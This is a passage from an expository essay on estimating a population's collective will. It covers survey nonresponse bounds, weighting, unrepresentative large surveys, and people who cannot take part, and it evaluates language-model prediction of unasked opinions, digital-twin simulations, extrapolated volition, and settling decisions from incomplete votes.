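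Suppose "acceptable" means a value of at least 0 and "good" means at least 1. If 69% of people call a plan acceptable and 31% call it good, its average value is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 58% and 42%, the average is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 2.5. This assumes that everybody uses "acceptable" and "good" in the same way. The experiments don't show that people do, because the anchor labels for the real datasets came from other reward models or from AI judges.

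Organisers could measure Bashir's beliefs by asking how likely he thinks the library law is to raise his taxes. Suppose he says 90% for the original law and 10% for a clearer version, and his repeated choices show that the two versions are worth −0.25 and 0.15 to him. The law is worth 0.4 more to him when he thinks a tax rise is 80 percentage points less likely, so a certain tax rise must be worth −0.5 and evening opening 0.2. The calculation works only if he weighs outcomes by their probability and the organisers know how to convert his choices into values.

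They could encourage honest answers by rewarding accurate forecasts, since everyone will eventually see whether taxes rise. Rawat also mentions payment schemes for judgments that nobody can check directly. Even with good measurements, recording 0.2 would replace Bashir's actual vote with a calculation of how he would vote if he knew the facts. Telling him about the parking fees and letting him vote again would be more respectful and need fewer assumptions.

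The simplest way to distinguish the three votes against the library law is to ask the voters why. Bashir would mention his taxes, Carmen would say she dislikes evening opening, and Anna would probably discover that she had misread the ballot.

People do not always know why they chose something, though. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Organisers would find this effect of position more easily by changing the order than by asking for explanations. People who vote strategically may also give false reasons that match their votes.

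An explanation is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too. A planner that always makes Bashir say the opposite of what he means would fit both his words and his votes. To learn anything from his explanation, an observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say. This is a normative assumption, but people rely on it in almost every conversation.

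## People who take no part

Asking Bashir for his reasons works only if he answers. Konya and colleagues count only voluntary actions, so people must be free to ignore an item or the whole exercise, and many do. Even if a deliberate abstention is a voluntary action, it leaves the entry unknown.

Suppose a town asks its 1,000 residents, on a website, whether it should hold more of its consultations online. Of the 400 who answer, 240, or 60%, agree. Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 residents like the idea. Then 240 of the 400 supporters answered, but only 160 of the 600 opponents did, because people who dislike online consultations tend to stay away from them.

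Statisticians call such answers "missing not at random" because whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been, even among people with the same recorded traits. Answers are "missing at random" if recorded traits, such as age, account for any link between silence and opinion. For example, older residents might answer less often, but the older residents who answer might hold the same mix of views as those who don't. The council would receive the same 400 answers in either case, so it couldn't tell the two cases apart from the answers alone.

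### The range that the answers allow

The economist Charles Manski proposed in 1989 to start by assuming nothing about silent people. Support in the whole town is the average of support among those who answer and those who don't, weighted by group size. If 40% of residents answer, 60% of those agree, and q is the unknown share of silent residents who agree, total support is (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × q), or 0.24 + 0.6q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, support is between 24% and 84%.

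The range is 60 points wide because 60% of people didn't answer. In a town of 100,000 with the same response rate and the same split, 40,000 answers would leave the range just as wide. Asking the same 400 people more questions wouldn't narrow it either, and matrix completion cannot fill in a row that has no answers. Silence is a more basic obstacle to complete knowledge than the endless list of items, because it arises even with one item in one town.

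If the council must report a single figure, the midpoint, 54%, is wrong by at most 30 points. The usual figure, 60%, is wrong by 36 points if every silent resident disagrees. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) gives a formula that adds sampling error to this worst case. The midpoint's total margin of error is 30.02 points with 400 answers and 30.00 with a million.

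In the summer of 2024, callers for a *New York Times* and Siena College poll tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 responded. Among those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. The poll's published margin of error was 2.8 points. But the response rate was about 1.4%, so without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the answers show only that Trump's support was between 0.7% and 99.4%.

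Nobody believes the true figure might have been 99%. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, later thought the results too large to be useful. But modest assumptions can narrow the range. If the council is confident that between 20% and 70% of silent residents agree, support lies between 36% and 66%. If instead the post office lost 200 invitations at random, then half of the 800 people who received one answered, and the range is 30% to 80%.

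*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this second idea to HIV tests in Malawi, treating results as missing at random if staff had been careless or the person had moved away. Carelessness is plausibly random, but moving could easily be connected with illness. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less belief, a general trade-off that Manski (2026) calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

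### What weighting assumes

Most survey organisations choose a precise estimate. Suppose 500 of the town's 1,000 residents are under 50. Of these, 300 answered and 70% of them agreed, while 100 of the 500 older residents answered and 30% of them agreed. Post-stratification weights each age group by its share of the population, so the estimate is (0.5 × 70%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 50%. This method assumes that within each group, the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

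Another method weights each answer by one divided by the person's chance of responding. Younger residents responded 60% of the time, so each of their answers counts as 1.67 people, and each older resident's answer counts as 5. The result is again 50%. This method assumes that organisers can work out everyone's chance of responding from recorded traits, and that nobody's chance is zero.

Both corrections moved the estimate towards the true 40%, but neither reached it, because opinion affected who answered within each age group. Dominitz and Manski note that weighting can also increase the error. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls the usual assumption behind survey weights implausible when people can refuse to respond.

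Weighting also reduces precision, since a few people's answers have to represent many people. By a standard formula, the town's 400 weighted answers are about as precise as 300 unweighted ones. And if no older residents had answered, weighting could not have included their views.

### A quarter of a million answers

Researchers can rarely check a survey of opinions against the truth, but during the COVID-19 pandemic they could check surveys that asked whether people had been vaccinated. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with official records for May 2021.

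| | Answers | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| US Census Bureau's online survey | 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos panel | 1,000 a round | 4 points |

Ipsos recruited its panel from randomly chosen addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had no internet at home. By April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

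Better weighting would not have been enough. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, which the Facebook survey did not, and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points. The way Ipsos recruited its respondents mattered more than the weighting. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Ipsos data using only age and gender, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time.

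The pattern was more extreme in India. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that a Facebook survey with about 25,000 responses a week overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a telephone survey of 2,700. Men made up 84% of the Facebook respondents, and still 66% after weighting, though they are 52% of Indian adults. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the vaccination benchmark, and 24 of those 29 were too high.

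The American and Indian studies both use a formula that shows why a larger sample helps so little. The error equals r × √((N − n)/n) × σ, where N is the population, n is the number of people who answer, σ is the spread of opinion, and r is the correlation between what people would say and whether they answer. In the Indian Facebook data, r was typically just 0.004. If a million of the world's 8 billion people answered a yes-or-no question that split humanity evenly, the same correlation would put the result off by 0.004 × 89 × 0.5, or 18 points, which is about the typical error of a random sample of eight people.

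Biased samples may measure differences better than overall rates. Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook surveys did relatively better on changes over time and gaps between men and women. But Bradley and colleagues found that the two large American surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Most entries in the Will matrix have no official record that could reveal such errors.

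### Who takes part

Organisers of online deliberation largely decide who hears about it. Gelauff could identify the country for 82 of the 119 Polis conversations. Of these, 22 took place in Slovakia and 12 in the United States, though the count partly reflects which conversations were easy to find. The median conversation had 332 voters, and a tenth of all participants cast only one vote.

Language also limits who takes part. Nine of the ten Polis and Remesh datasets in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* are in English. The paper adds four consultations from the platform Make.org, with almost 90,000 participants. The largest, about the future of Europe, had 54,421 participants in 22 languages, all official languages of the European Union.

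Surveys about AI have similar gaps. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in seven countries and weighted the results by age, gender and education. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed mostly millennial Europeans, only in English, and could not reach rural communities with little access to technology.

The Global Dialogues surveys, which ask about 1,000 people in 50 to 70 countries for their views on AI, come closer to a worldwide record. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) scored how well the participants match the world's population by country, gender and age together. A perfect match scores 1, and the surveys averaged 0.34, so about two-thirds of each sample was in the wrong groups. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79, because there are so many groups. After weighting, each survey was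 about as informative as 189 answers. That figure was only about 96 when the groups were urban and rural residents of each country, because online surveys reach so few rural people.

A larger survey does not necessarily match the world's population more closely. The World Values Survey averaged about 57,600 people per round but only 40 countries, and scored 0.20. Its sample was still far more useful for estimation, equivalent to about 5,700 people after weighting, though that figure applies only to the groups it reached.

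Konya and colleagues acknowledge that internet access limits all online methods. Yang and colleagues estimate that 40% of Indian adults actively used Facebook in 2021, compared with 87% of Americans. If a quarter of humanity could not get online, the range of possible support among all humanity would be at least 25 percentage points wide after any online vote, even if everyone else answered.

Developers who train AI on people's ratings face the same problem. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, point out that the raters select themselves, that some people refuse or are unable to take part, and that willing participants may skip sensitive questions. None of these biases shrinks as the dataset grows.

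### People who cannot act in the required way

Konya and colleagues give everyone a row from birth, so roughly 260 million rows belong to children under two. Hobbes thought that even animals deliberate and have wills, so on his account a baby who reaches for a bottle may have one too. But a baby has no considered judgment about matters such as bus fares, so most of its row is empty, and better surveys could not fill it.

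Severe cognitive disabilities do not all leave a person's row entirely blank. One person may have firm views about the town but be unable to speak or press a button. An eye-tracking device or a patient interviewer might reveal those views. Another may care a great deal about who helps with breakfast and have no view on taxes. Treating either person's row as blank would discard wants that careful observers could find. But the conditions for sensing also require people to understand how an action will affect the future, and someone who pushes away a plate may not have that understanding.

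People under coercion can act, but their actions may express someone else's will. Suppose 40 of the town's 400 answers came from people whose employer or spouse told them what to click, and nobody knows which 40. The number of respondents who really agree could then be anywhere from 200 to 280, and support in the town anywhere from 20% to 88%. Coercion of only 4% of residents has widened the range by 8 points, so each unidentified coerced answer adds twice as much uncertainty as a missing one. Organisers should remove coerced answers if they can identify them, but the answers removed will rarely be a random sample, because people have little reason to coerce those who already agree with them.

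### The dead and the not yet born

The Will matrix covers only living people, but many of the dead left evidence of what they wanted, such as votes, letters and legal wills, and some of their wishes concern the future. If Bashir dies next year, his wish for the market hall to stand until 2100 will be as clear as it is now. People commonly honour such wishes about property and burial. However, the dead cannot reconsider when circumstances change, and they far outnumber the living. If each of them had an equal row, they could outvote the living on whether to build a data centre, which most of them had never heard of and would not have to live beside.

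Future people will live with today's decisions for longest, which is the best reason to include them, but they have performed no actions from which to learn their will. Today's decisions also affect who will be born and what those people will want. Children may prefer the kind of town they grow up in, whether it has no cars or a ring road. There may therefore be no fixed set of future wills for the town to discover before it chooses.

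### Three ways to treat an empty row

Suppose 950 of the town's 1,000 residents answer a different question, about a new plan, and 494 of them support it. The other 50 are infants or people who cannot communicate an answer.

| Treatment of the 50 rows | Support for the plan |
|---|---|
| Left out | 52% |
| Filled by proxies, 20 of whom say yes | 51.4% |
| Treated as unknown | 49.4% to 54.4% |

Leaving the rows out is simple and avoids inventing opinions. It is also accurate if the council claims only to report what 950 people think. But if the council presents 52% as the will of the whole town, it assumes the other 50 would divide the same way. Also, nothing in the record would lead a system built to serve the recorded will to protect the people left out.

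Proxies can at least represent people who take no part. A long-term carer may know what a person enjoys and fears, and could try to report that instead of judging what would be good for them. But a proxy's answer is the proxy's own voluntary action. Parents who answer for a baby may repeat their own opinion, which then counts twice. A proxy's interests may also conflict with the person's, as when a carer answers a question about funding for care, and often nobody can check the answer.

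Treating the entries as unknown avoids both problems, but the council can then no longer tell from the table whether most residents support the plan. This is the most accurate way to describe an adult who is offline or coerced, because that person has a will and the council doesn't know it. It fits infants less well, since it implies that they have a hidden opinion on every item. Their interests probably need to be protected by something other than an entry in the matrix.

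Including future people makes the range of possible support too wide to be useful. If 8 billion living people all answered an item and 90% agreed, but 80 billion future people counted equally, total support could be anywhere from 8% to 99%. An institution that wants to consider future people would have to appoint proxies or limit what the living may decide. People born in 2040 might eventually be able to say whether their proxies had guessed correctly, but growing up in a town the proxies helped to choose may have shaped their views.

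## Using language models to predict unasked answers

Even people who take part leave most items unanswered. Matrix completion cannot predict answers to an item that nobody has voted on, but elicitation inference can also use a language model to draw on the item's wording.

*Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) presents STUMP, a model that combines the two approaches. Remesh has used it to fill in missing votes.

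### From a few votes to a full column

Suppose the town's website lists 500 items and each resident votes on 20. A language model converts each item's wording into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. From the votes, STUMP learns a rule for shortening these lists and, for each person, a list of the same shorter length. To predict whether a person will agree with an item, it multiplies each number in the person's list by the corresponding number in the item's shortened list, adds up the products and converts the total, s, into a probability of agreement, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

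Suppose the short lists have only two numbers, which track how far an item restricts cars and how much it costs taxpayers. (In real models the numbers rarely have such clear meanings.) Carmen's numbers, based on her votes, are 2 and −1. Someone adds the item "The river has a footbridge closed to motorbikes", which condenses to 0.8 and 0.3. Her total is (2 × 0.8) − (1 × 0.3) = 1.3, so the predicted chance that she agrees is 79%.

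The model can fill the whole column before anyone has voted on the footbridge, because the condensing rule works on any text. But the rule comes from votes on other items, so its predictions will be unreliable if people care about the footbridge for a reason that played no part in those votes, or if two similarly worded items divide people differently.

The probabilities also help organisers to choose the next question. Suppose Carmen has just joined, and the model gives her a 50% chance of favouring restrictions on cars and a 50% chance of opposing them. Someone in favour would support a new bus lane with 90% probability, and someone against with 10%. The model also gives her a 50% chance of liking green benches, which is unrelated to anything else on the list. Both votes are equally hard to predict, but organisers would learn more from her vote on the bus lane. If she supports it, the chance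 that she favours restrictions rises from 50% to 90%, which changes the predictions for every item about traffic, while her vote on the benches would settle only that entry.

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya and colleagues describe a survey method that picks the questions that should most reduce uncertainty in the remaining predictions. At the time, Remesh picked items at random. Random selection wastes more of people's time, but it is more likely to turn up a concern that the model has no factor for.

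Konya and colleagues reported in 2022 that the number of answers needed from each person stays constant as people and items increase. If 20 answers per person were enough to approximate humanity's will, each person would need 200 seconds instead of 34 lifetimes. Revel and Pénigaud give the reported accuracy of STUMP's predictions as 75% to 80%.

### Accurate votes and distorted totals

*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* compared STUMP with several other methods on 14 consultations. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the votes, used 15% to choose its settings and tested it on the remaining 15%. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on "agree" votes and its accuracy on "disagree" votes. If 90% of votes are "agree", a model that always predicts "agree" is right 90% of the time but has a balanced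 accuracy of 50%.

*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* also tested whether the completed tables gave a fair picture of the group, and found that this was only weakly related to accuracy. Differences in balanced accuracy explained 5% of the variation in how many items kept a plausible approval rate, and 13% of the variation in how badly the models distorted the approval rates of political groups. The most accurate method, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and items, ranked fifth on plausible approval rates and sixth on group distortion. The paper judges STUMP the best compromise because it was slightly less accurate but distorted the picture less.

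A predicted approval rate counted as plausible if it fell inside the 95% confidence interval calculated from the votes people had cast. No method predicted plausible rates for more than 95% of the items in any consultation. Some predictions outside the interval could still be correct, because the people who skipped an item may disagree with those who voted on it.

The researchers also measured, for each item, the model's error on the demographic group whose approval rate it predicted worst. Even with the best method, that error averaged 21.7 percentage points. This figure is probably inflated because two of the three consultations with demographic data had only about six votes per item in total, so one wrong prediction could greatly change a group's predicted rate.

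The results also complicate the claim about a constant number of answers. In the 2022 study, accuracy stopped improving after about five answers per person. In the later study, balanced accuracy in predicting individual votes kept improving as the number of votes per person rose from 1 to 16, but the plausibility of the overall approval rates hardly changed.

The researchers held back votes at random, so nearly every test item also had votes in the training data. The study therefore shows how well models predict missing votes on items that some people have already voted on, but it provides little evidence about how well they predict votes from an item's wording alone.

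### Simulating named people

Other researchers give a language model a long record of one person and ask it to answer as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours, and they also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers compared simulated and real answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They withheld each answer they were testing and removed questions that largely repeated others or the interview. The results below come from a revised version of the paper that uses Claude Opus 5.5.

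| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People contradict themselves, so 79.5% is a more sensible standard than 100%. Simulations that used personal records closed about two-thirds of the gap between demographic guessing and that standard. A smaller open model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

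The records did not help predict people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the fullest records missed those choices by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. This failure matters for the Will matrix because the games had known consequences, so they come closer than the survey to what Konya and colleagues count as expressing a will.

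In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues set a harder test with new questions. They simulated people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, each of whom had already answered more than 500 questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, had reported that simulations matched people's answers 87% as accurately as people matched their own when asked again. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. An accuracy of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means every answer was wrong by the full length of the scale.

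| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers score 0.629, so a figure near 0.75 is only about 0.12 better than random. The 500 answers improved the correlation more than the accuracy, meaning that they helped more with ranking people than with predicting how each person would answer. Suppose Anna's real answer is 3 and Carmen's is 5. Predicting 4 for both misses each answer by one point, and so does predicting 4 for Anna and 6 for Carmen, but only the second pair of predictions ranks Carmen above Anna.

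Park and colleagues may have got better results partly because they used a newer model, although Peng and colleagues tried several alternatives and never got a correlation above about 0.23. The difference in questions probably matters more. A survey about attitudes to religion and politics overlaps with what people say about their lives. By Park and colleagues' own analysis, the interviews contained the answer to about one test question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The studies by Peng and colleagues were often about things that nothing in the record addressed, which is also true of most of the Will matrix.

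### Getting the group right and the people wrong

A simulation can reproduce a group's average while revealing almost nothing about its members. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated answers in 12 experiments from the same dataset. In one, the simulation matched the effect of a question's wording fairly well, since the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the simulated answers by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between real and simulated answers was 0.003, so shuffling the simulated answers among them would have made almost no difference. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028.

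Simulated averages can also be wrong. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, they differed from the real averages by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations, which makes them about as reliable as asking ten people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general measure of a simulation's quality.

Organisers can use a sample of real answers to correct bias in the average prediction. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a town's 1,000 residents support a plan. The council asks 100 randomly chosen residents, and 60% say yes. The model had predicted 72% for those same people, which is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the town is 70 − 12 = 58%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the bias even if the predictions are poor.

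The predictions make the estimate more precise only if they distinguish one person from another. With plenty of predictions, the variance of the estimate falls by at most a fraction r², where r is the correlation between predictions and real answers. If r were 0.7, 100 real answers combined with the predictions would give about the same precision as 196 real answers alone. At 0.2, the correlation in the studies by Peng and colleagues, the equivalent is about 104 real answers, and at 0.028 the gain is less than a tenth of one answer.

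### Minorities and unfamiliar questions

Models tend to make unusual people seem more average than they are. In 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues studied, simulated answers varied less than real ones. The simulations were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four older models use people's Facebook posts to answer a personality questionnaire for them. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of each trait and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise lists studying differences between people among the least defensible uses of simulations.

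Better records can make predictions more equally accurate across groups. When Park and colleagues based predictions on interviews and surveys instead of demographic traits, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, and the gap by education fell from 6.9 to 2.7. Neither of the smaller gaps exceeds the corresponding gap in how consistently people answer. However, the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9. All of the participants had volunteered for long interviews in English, so the results provide little evidence about people who would refuse one.

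Unfamiliar questions cause a different kind of error. Peng and colleagues found that the simulations reproduced people's tendency to keep a preset answer in a well-known experiment, but not in a new one. A description of the well-known experiment was probably in the model's training data. A test made up of familiar questions can therefore overstate how well a model would predict answers to unfamiliar ones, such as a question about a data centre in a market hall.

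High average accuracy can hide a complete failure for a small group. Suppose a model predicts how 1,000 residents would vote on 100 items. Fifty residents use wheelchairs, and all of them disagree with the majority on the 40 items that affect access, such as replacing the parking bays by the shops with trees. The model has no record of who uses a wheelchair, so it predicts the majority's answer for them on all 40.

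| | Predictions | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other residents | 95,000 | 7,600 | 92% |
| Wheelchair users, access items | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Wheelchair users, other items | 3,000 | 400 | 87% |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90% |

If the 7,600 errors about other residents go in both directions, they mostly cancel in the totals, but the 2,000 errors about access do not. If 570 of the other residents want the trees and no wheelchair user does, real support is 57%, but the model reports 62% because it counts 50 wheelchair users as voting to lose their parking. A better model could make this harder to notice, because correcting every error about the other residents would raise overall accuracy to 97.6% and leave the access items as wrong as before.

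A random test of 1,000 votes would contain about 100 errors, and only about 20 would be of this kind. Organisers who had recorded wheelchair use could find the problem easily, because accuracy would be about 52% for wheelchair users and 92% for everyone else. But they could not make this comparison for groups they had not thought to record.

### What a held-out test can establish

A held-out test compares a model's predictions with votes that people cast but the model did not see. If the organisers draw those votes at random, the test is good evidence of how accurately the model predicts other votes by the same people on the same list of items. It is weaker evidence of how accurately the model predicts the answers people left blank, because people choose what to skip.

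Organisers can make the test harder by holding back whole items, or every item on one topic. Holding back everything about the river, for example, would show whether votes on roads and buses help to predict votes on a footbridge. This still wouldn't test predictions about topics nobody has raised. Extending the test also requires somebody to answer more questions, so the evidence for the predictions is always a finite set of voluntary actions.

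A model can also predict a person's vote correctly without identifying what the person wants. If it predicts Bashir's mistaken vote against the library law, it passes the test but has learned nothing about whether he wants the library open in the evenings.

### What people would want if they knew more

Some researchers want to predict what people would want without such mistakes. The best-known version of this idea is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wants would then agree. Konya and colleagues describe this as a kind of error correction that turns a Will matrix with misinformed entries into one without any.

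Models sometimes improve on people's choices without anyone asking them to. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, had groups of four people elect a leader for a survival exercise, then gave language models the same people's profiles and discussions. When participants could see one another's names and genders, the human groups elected men 64% of the time and often passed over the most capable candidate. Gemini 2.5 Flash largely reproduced their choices. Claude Haiku 3.5 picked more capable leaders but matched the real elections less often, which made it a worse predictor of what the groups wanted.

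An election can test a model's predictions of how people will vote, but it cannot test predictions of what they would want if they were fully informed, which Yudkowsky's proposal requires. Suppose two systems predict the same votes from Carmen as she is now, but one predicts that she would support the data centre if she were fully informed, and the other predicts that she would oppose it. If she reads both predictions and sides with one, her choice may be wrong because she lacks the knowledge her fully informed self would have.

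Smaller extrapolations can be tested. If a system predicts that Bashir would support the library law once he knew that parking fees would pay for it, the town can tell him and let him vote again. Deliberative polls do something similar for groups by asking a representative sample the same questions before and after it studies and discusses an issue. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the result describes a hypothetical public, better informed than the real one. Such a poll can confirm a prediction about what people would think after a weekend of discussion, but not about what they would think with full knowledge, because the next argument might change their minds again, as happened to Vinding.

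Supporters of prediction can reply that people don't have to take the predictions on trust. Konya and colleagues suggest showing participants the votes a model has predicted for them, and perhaps letting them question the model about what it has learned. Revel and Pénigaud argue that any picture of the collective will is fallible, and that people should use it as a guide and question it regularly.

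This is a good reply for ordinary predictions. Carmen could check 100 predicted votes in about 17 minutes. If the model is 90% accurate for her, she should find about ten mistakes. Each correction is a new voluntary action and improves the record. She can't check everything, since reading a prediction takes about as long as answering the question. Seeing a predicted "yes" may also make her more likely to say yes, as a preset answer can.

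The reply works less well for extrapolation. If Carmen says she would never support the data centre and the system accepts her objection, it is following her present will. If it overrules her because it predicts she would think differently with more knowledge, her right to object does not protect her. A right to contest predictions is a good reason to trust an institution that uses them, but it doesn't show that the extrapolation is true.

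### Where the information comes from

A language model predicts Carmen's missing answers from her own record, other people's answers and the text it was trained on, so its predictions add no information about her beyond those sources. This method assumes that similar people give similar answers to similar items. If Carmen and a neighbour have identical records, the model makes the same predictions for both. If they would vote differently on the data centre, the model must be wrong about one of them.

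The text a language model is trained on adds to the information a consultation collects. Park and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model to predict answers from demographic traits and survey answers, using other participants' answers to the same question as training data. It was right 72.6% of the time. The language model reached 72.8% without any other participant's answers, though it also had the interviews. With survey answers alone, it reached 69.3%. Its training on human writing still made up for much of the information it lacked from other participants' answers.

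Peng and colleagues' results suggest the same. Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629. The language model reached 0.734 with no information about the person, and adding the person's 500 answers raised this by only 0.014. Part of the larger gain may be trivial, since guessing near the middle of a scale usually beats answering at random. The rest comes from the model's knowledge of people in general, which is weighted towards those who write a lot.

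Most of that writing would not count as sensing the will under Konya and colleagues' conditions, because the people who wrote it did not expect a system to act on it. It is still evidence about what people want, but like votes, there is only a finite amount of it.

Matrix completion filled in 0 for Alice's back pain, but a language model would almost certainly predict that she wants to be free of it, since people have written a great deal about pain and hardly anyone likes it. The model would have more trouble predicting what the nurse who walks home over the footbridge after a late shift wants. If no record mentions her shifts or her route, it will predict the same answer for her as for her neighbours about closing the bridge at midnight.

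## How much must be known to make a decision

It is hard to predict how a particular nurse would vote on closing the footbridge at midnight, but much easier to estimate what share of people would vote to close it. Many decisions depend only on such shares.

### Averages from random answers

Suppose organisers ask n randomly chosen people whether they agree with an item. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the share agreeing in the sample differs from the true share by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Asking ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.03²), or about 2,050, people is therefore enough to get within 3 percentage points on one item with 95% confidence.

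With 8 billion items, the chance that at least one estimate is too far off is at most the sum of the chances for each item. Keeping that sum to 5% takes ln(2 × 8 billion/0.05)/(2 × 0.03²) answers per item, or about 14,700. So about seven times as many answers per item as a single item would need are enough to keep all 8 billion estimates close at once.

In the scenario of Konya and colleagues there are as many people as items, so each person would give 14,700 answers. At ten seconds per answer, this would take each person about 41 hours, whereas answering for every item would take 34 lifetimes. The organisers would observe only about 0.0002% of the matrix's entries and would not need to assume that it has low rank.

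Three other assumptions would be necessary. The people who answer each item must be drawn at random from everyone alive. Nobody drawn may refuse, since even a slight link between opinion and willingness to answer can make a huge survey inaccurate. The list of items must also be fixed. The number of answers needed per item grows slowly as the list gets longer, but every new item still needs its own answers. The 10⁴² statements that could fit into a Polis comment would each need about 56,000 answers, which is more than humanity could ever supply.

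The method also saves little in a small population. For the 3,940 ideas from Bowling Green, the same formula requires answers on each idea from about 6,650 residents, or 84% of those who took part.

Averages are enough if the town decides by adding up scores, but not if it decides by the score of the worst-off person, because averages don't show who that is.

### When an option is settled

Let S(a, W) be the collective score of option a if the complete Will matrix is W. Option a is settled, meaning that enough is known to choose it, if S(a, W) is greater than S(b, W) for every other option b and every matrix W that agrees with the observed entries. Social choice researchers call such an option a necessary winner, and an option that wins under at least one such matrix a possible winner. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (Imber, Israel and colleagues, 2021) applies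 this approach to elections with several winners.

Suppose a village of 100 people can afford one of three projects and will choose the one with the most support.

| | Yes | No | Not yet asked | Possible support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 58 | 30 | 12 | 58 to 70 |
| Playground | 40 | 45 | 15 | 40 to 55 |
| Bandstand | 25 | 55 | 20 | 25 to 45 |

The footbridge is settled, because it wins in all of the roughly 140 trillion ways to fill in the table's 47 missing answers.

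Now suppose that only 40 people have rejected the playground and 20 have not yet answered. Its support could reach 60, so the footbridge is no longer certain to win. Each new "yes" to the footbridge or "no" to the playground narrows the gap between the footbridge's confirmed support and the playground's possible support by one, and three such answers would settle the choice. The bandstand can't win, so its 20 missing answers aren't needed.

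If 60% of humanity supports one option and 40% another, organisers who ask people at random would have to ask about 6.7 billion of them to be certain that the remaining answers couldn't change the result. If the organisers accept 95% confidence, 240 random answers about each option are enough, even with a third option that 25% support.

### A fair shortlist from a few votes

For some decisions, even perfect knowledge of the averages is not enough. Organisers of online consultations often need a shortlist of comments that represents the participants. If 51% agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, a list of the most popular comments leaves out the 49% entirely.

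Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, studied how to avoid this when each participant sees only a few comments. In the Polis consultation on ride-hailing in Taiwan, participants voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 comments. Their fairness condition, justified representation, applies to a shortlist of k comments. If a group of at least 1/k of the participants all agree with some comment, at least one member of the group must agree with something on the shortlist.

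Suppose the shortlist has two places, half the participants agree only with comment 1, and the other half agree only with comments 2 and 3. Each comment has 50% support, but a fair shortlist must include comment 1. Organisers can discover this only if some participants vote on at least two of the three comments.

For longer shortlists, organisers may have to find patterns that involve many comments at once. Halpern and colleagues proved that if organisers fix all the questions in advance, the number of participants they need can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. For 197 comments, the eleventh power is about 10²⁵.

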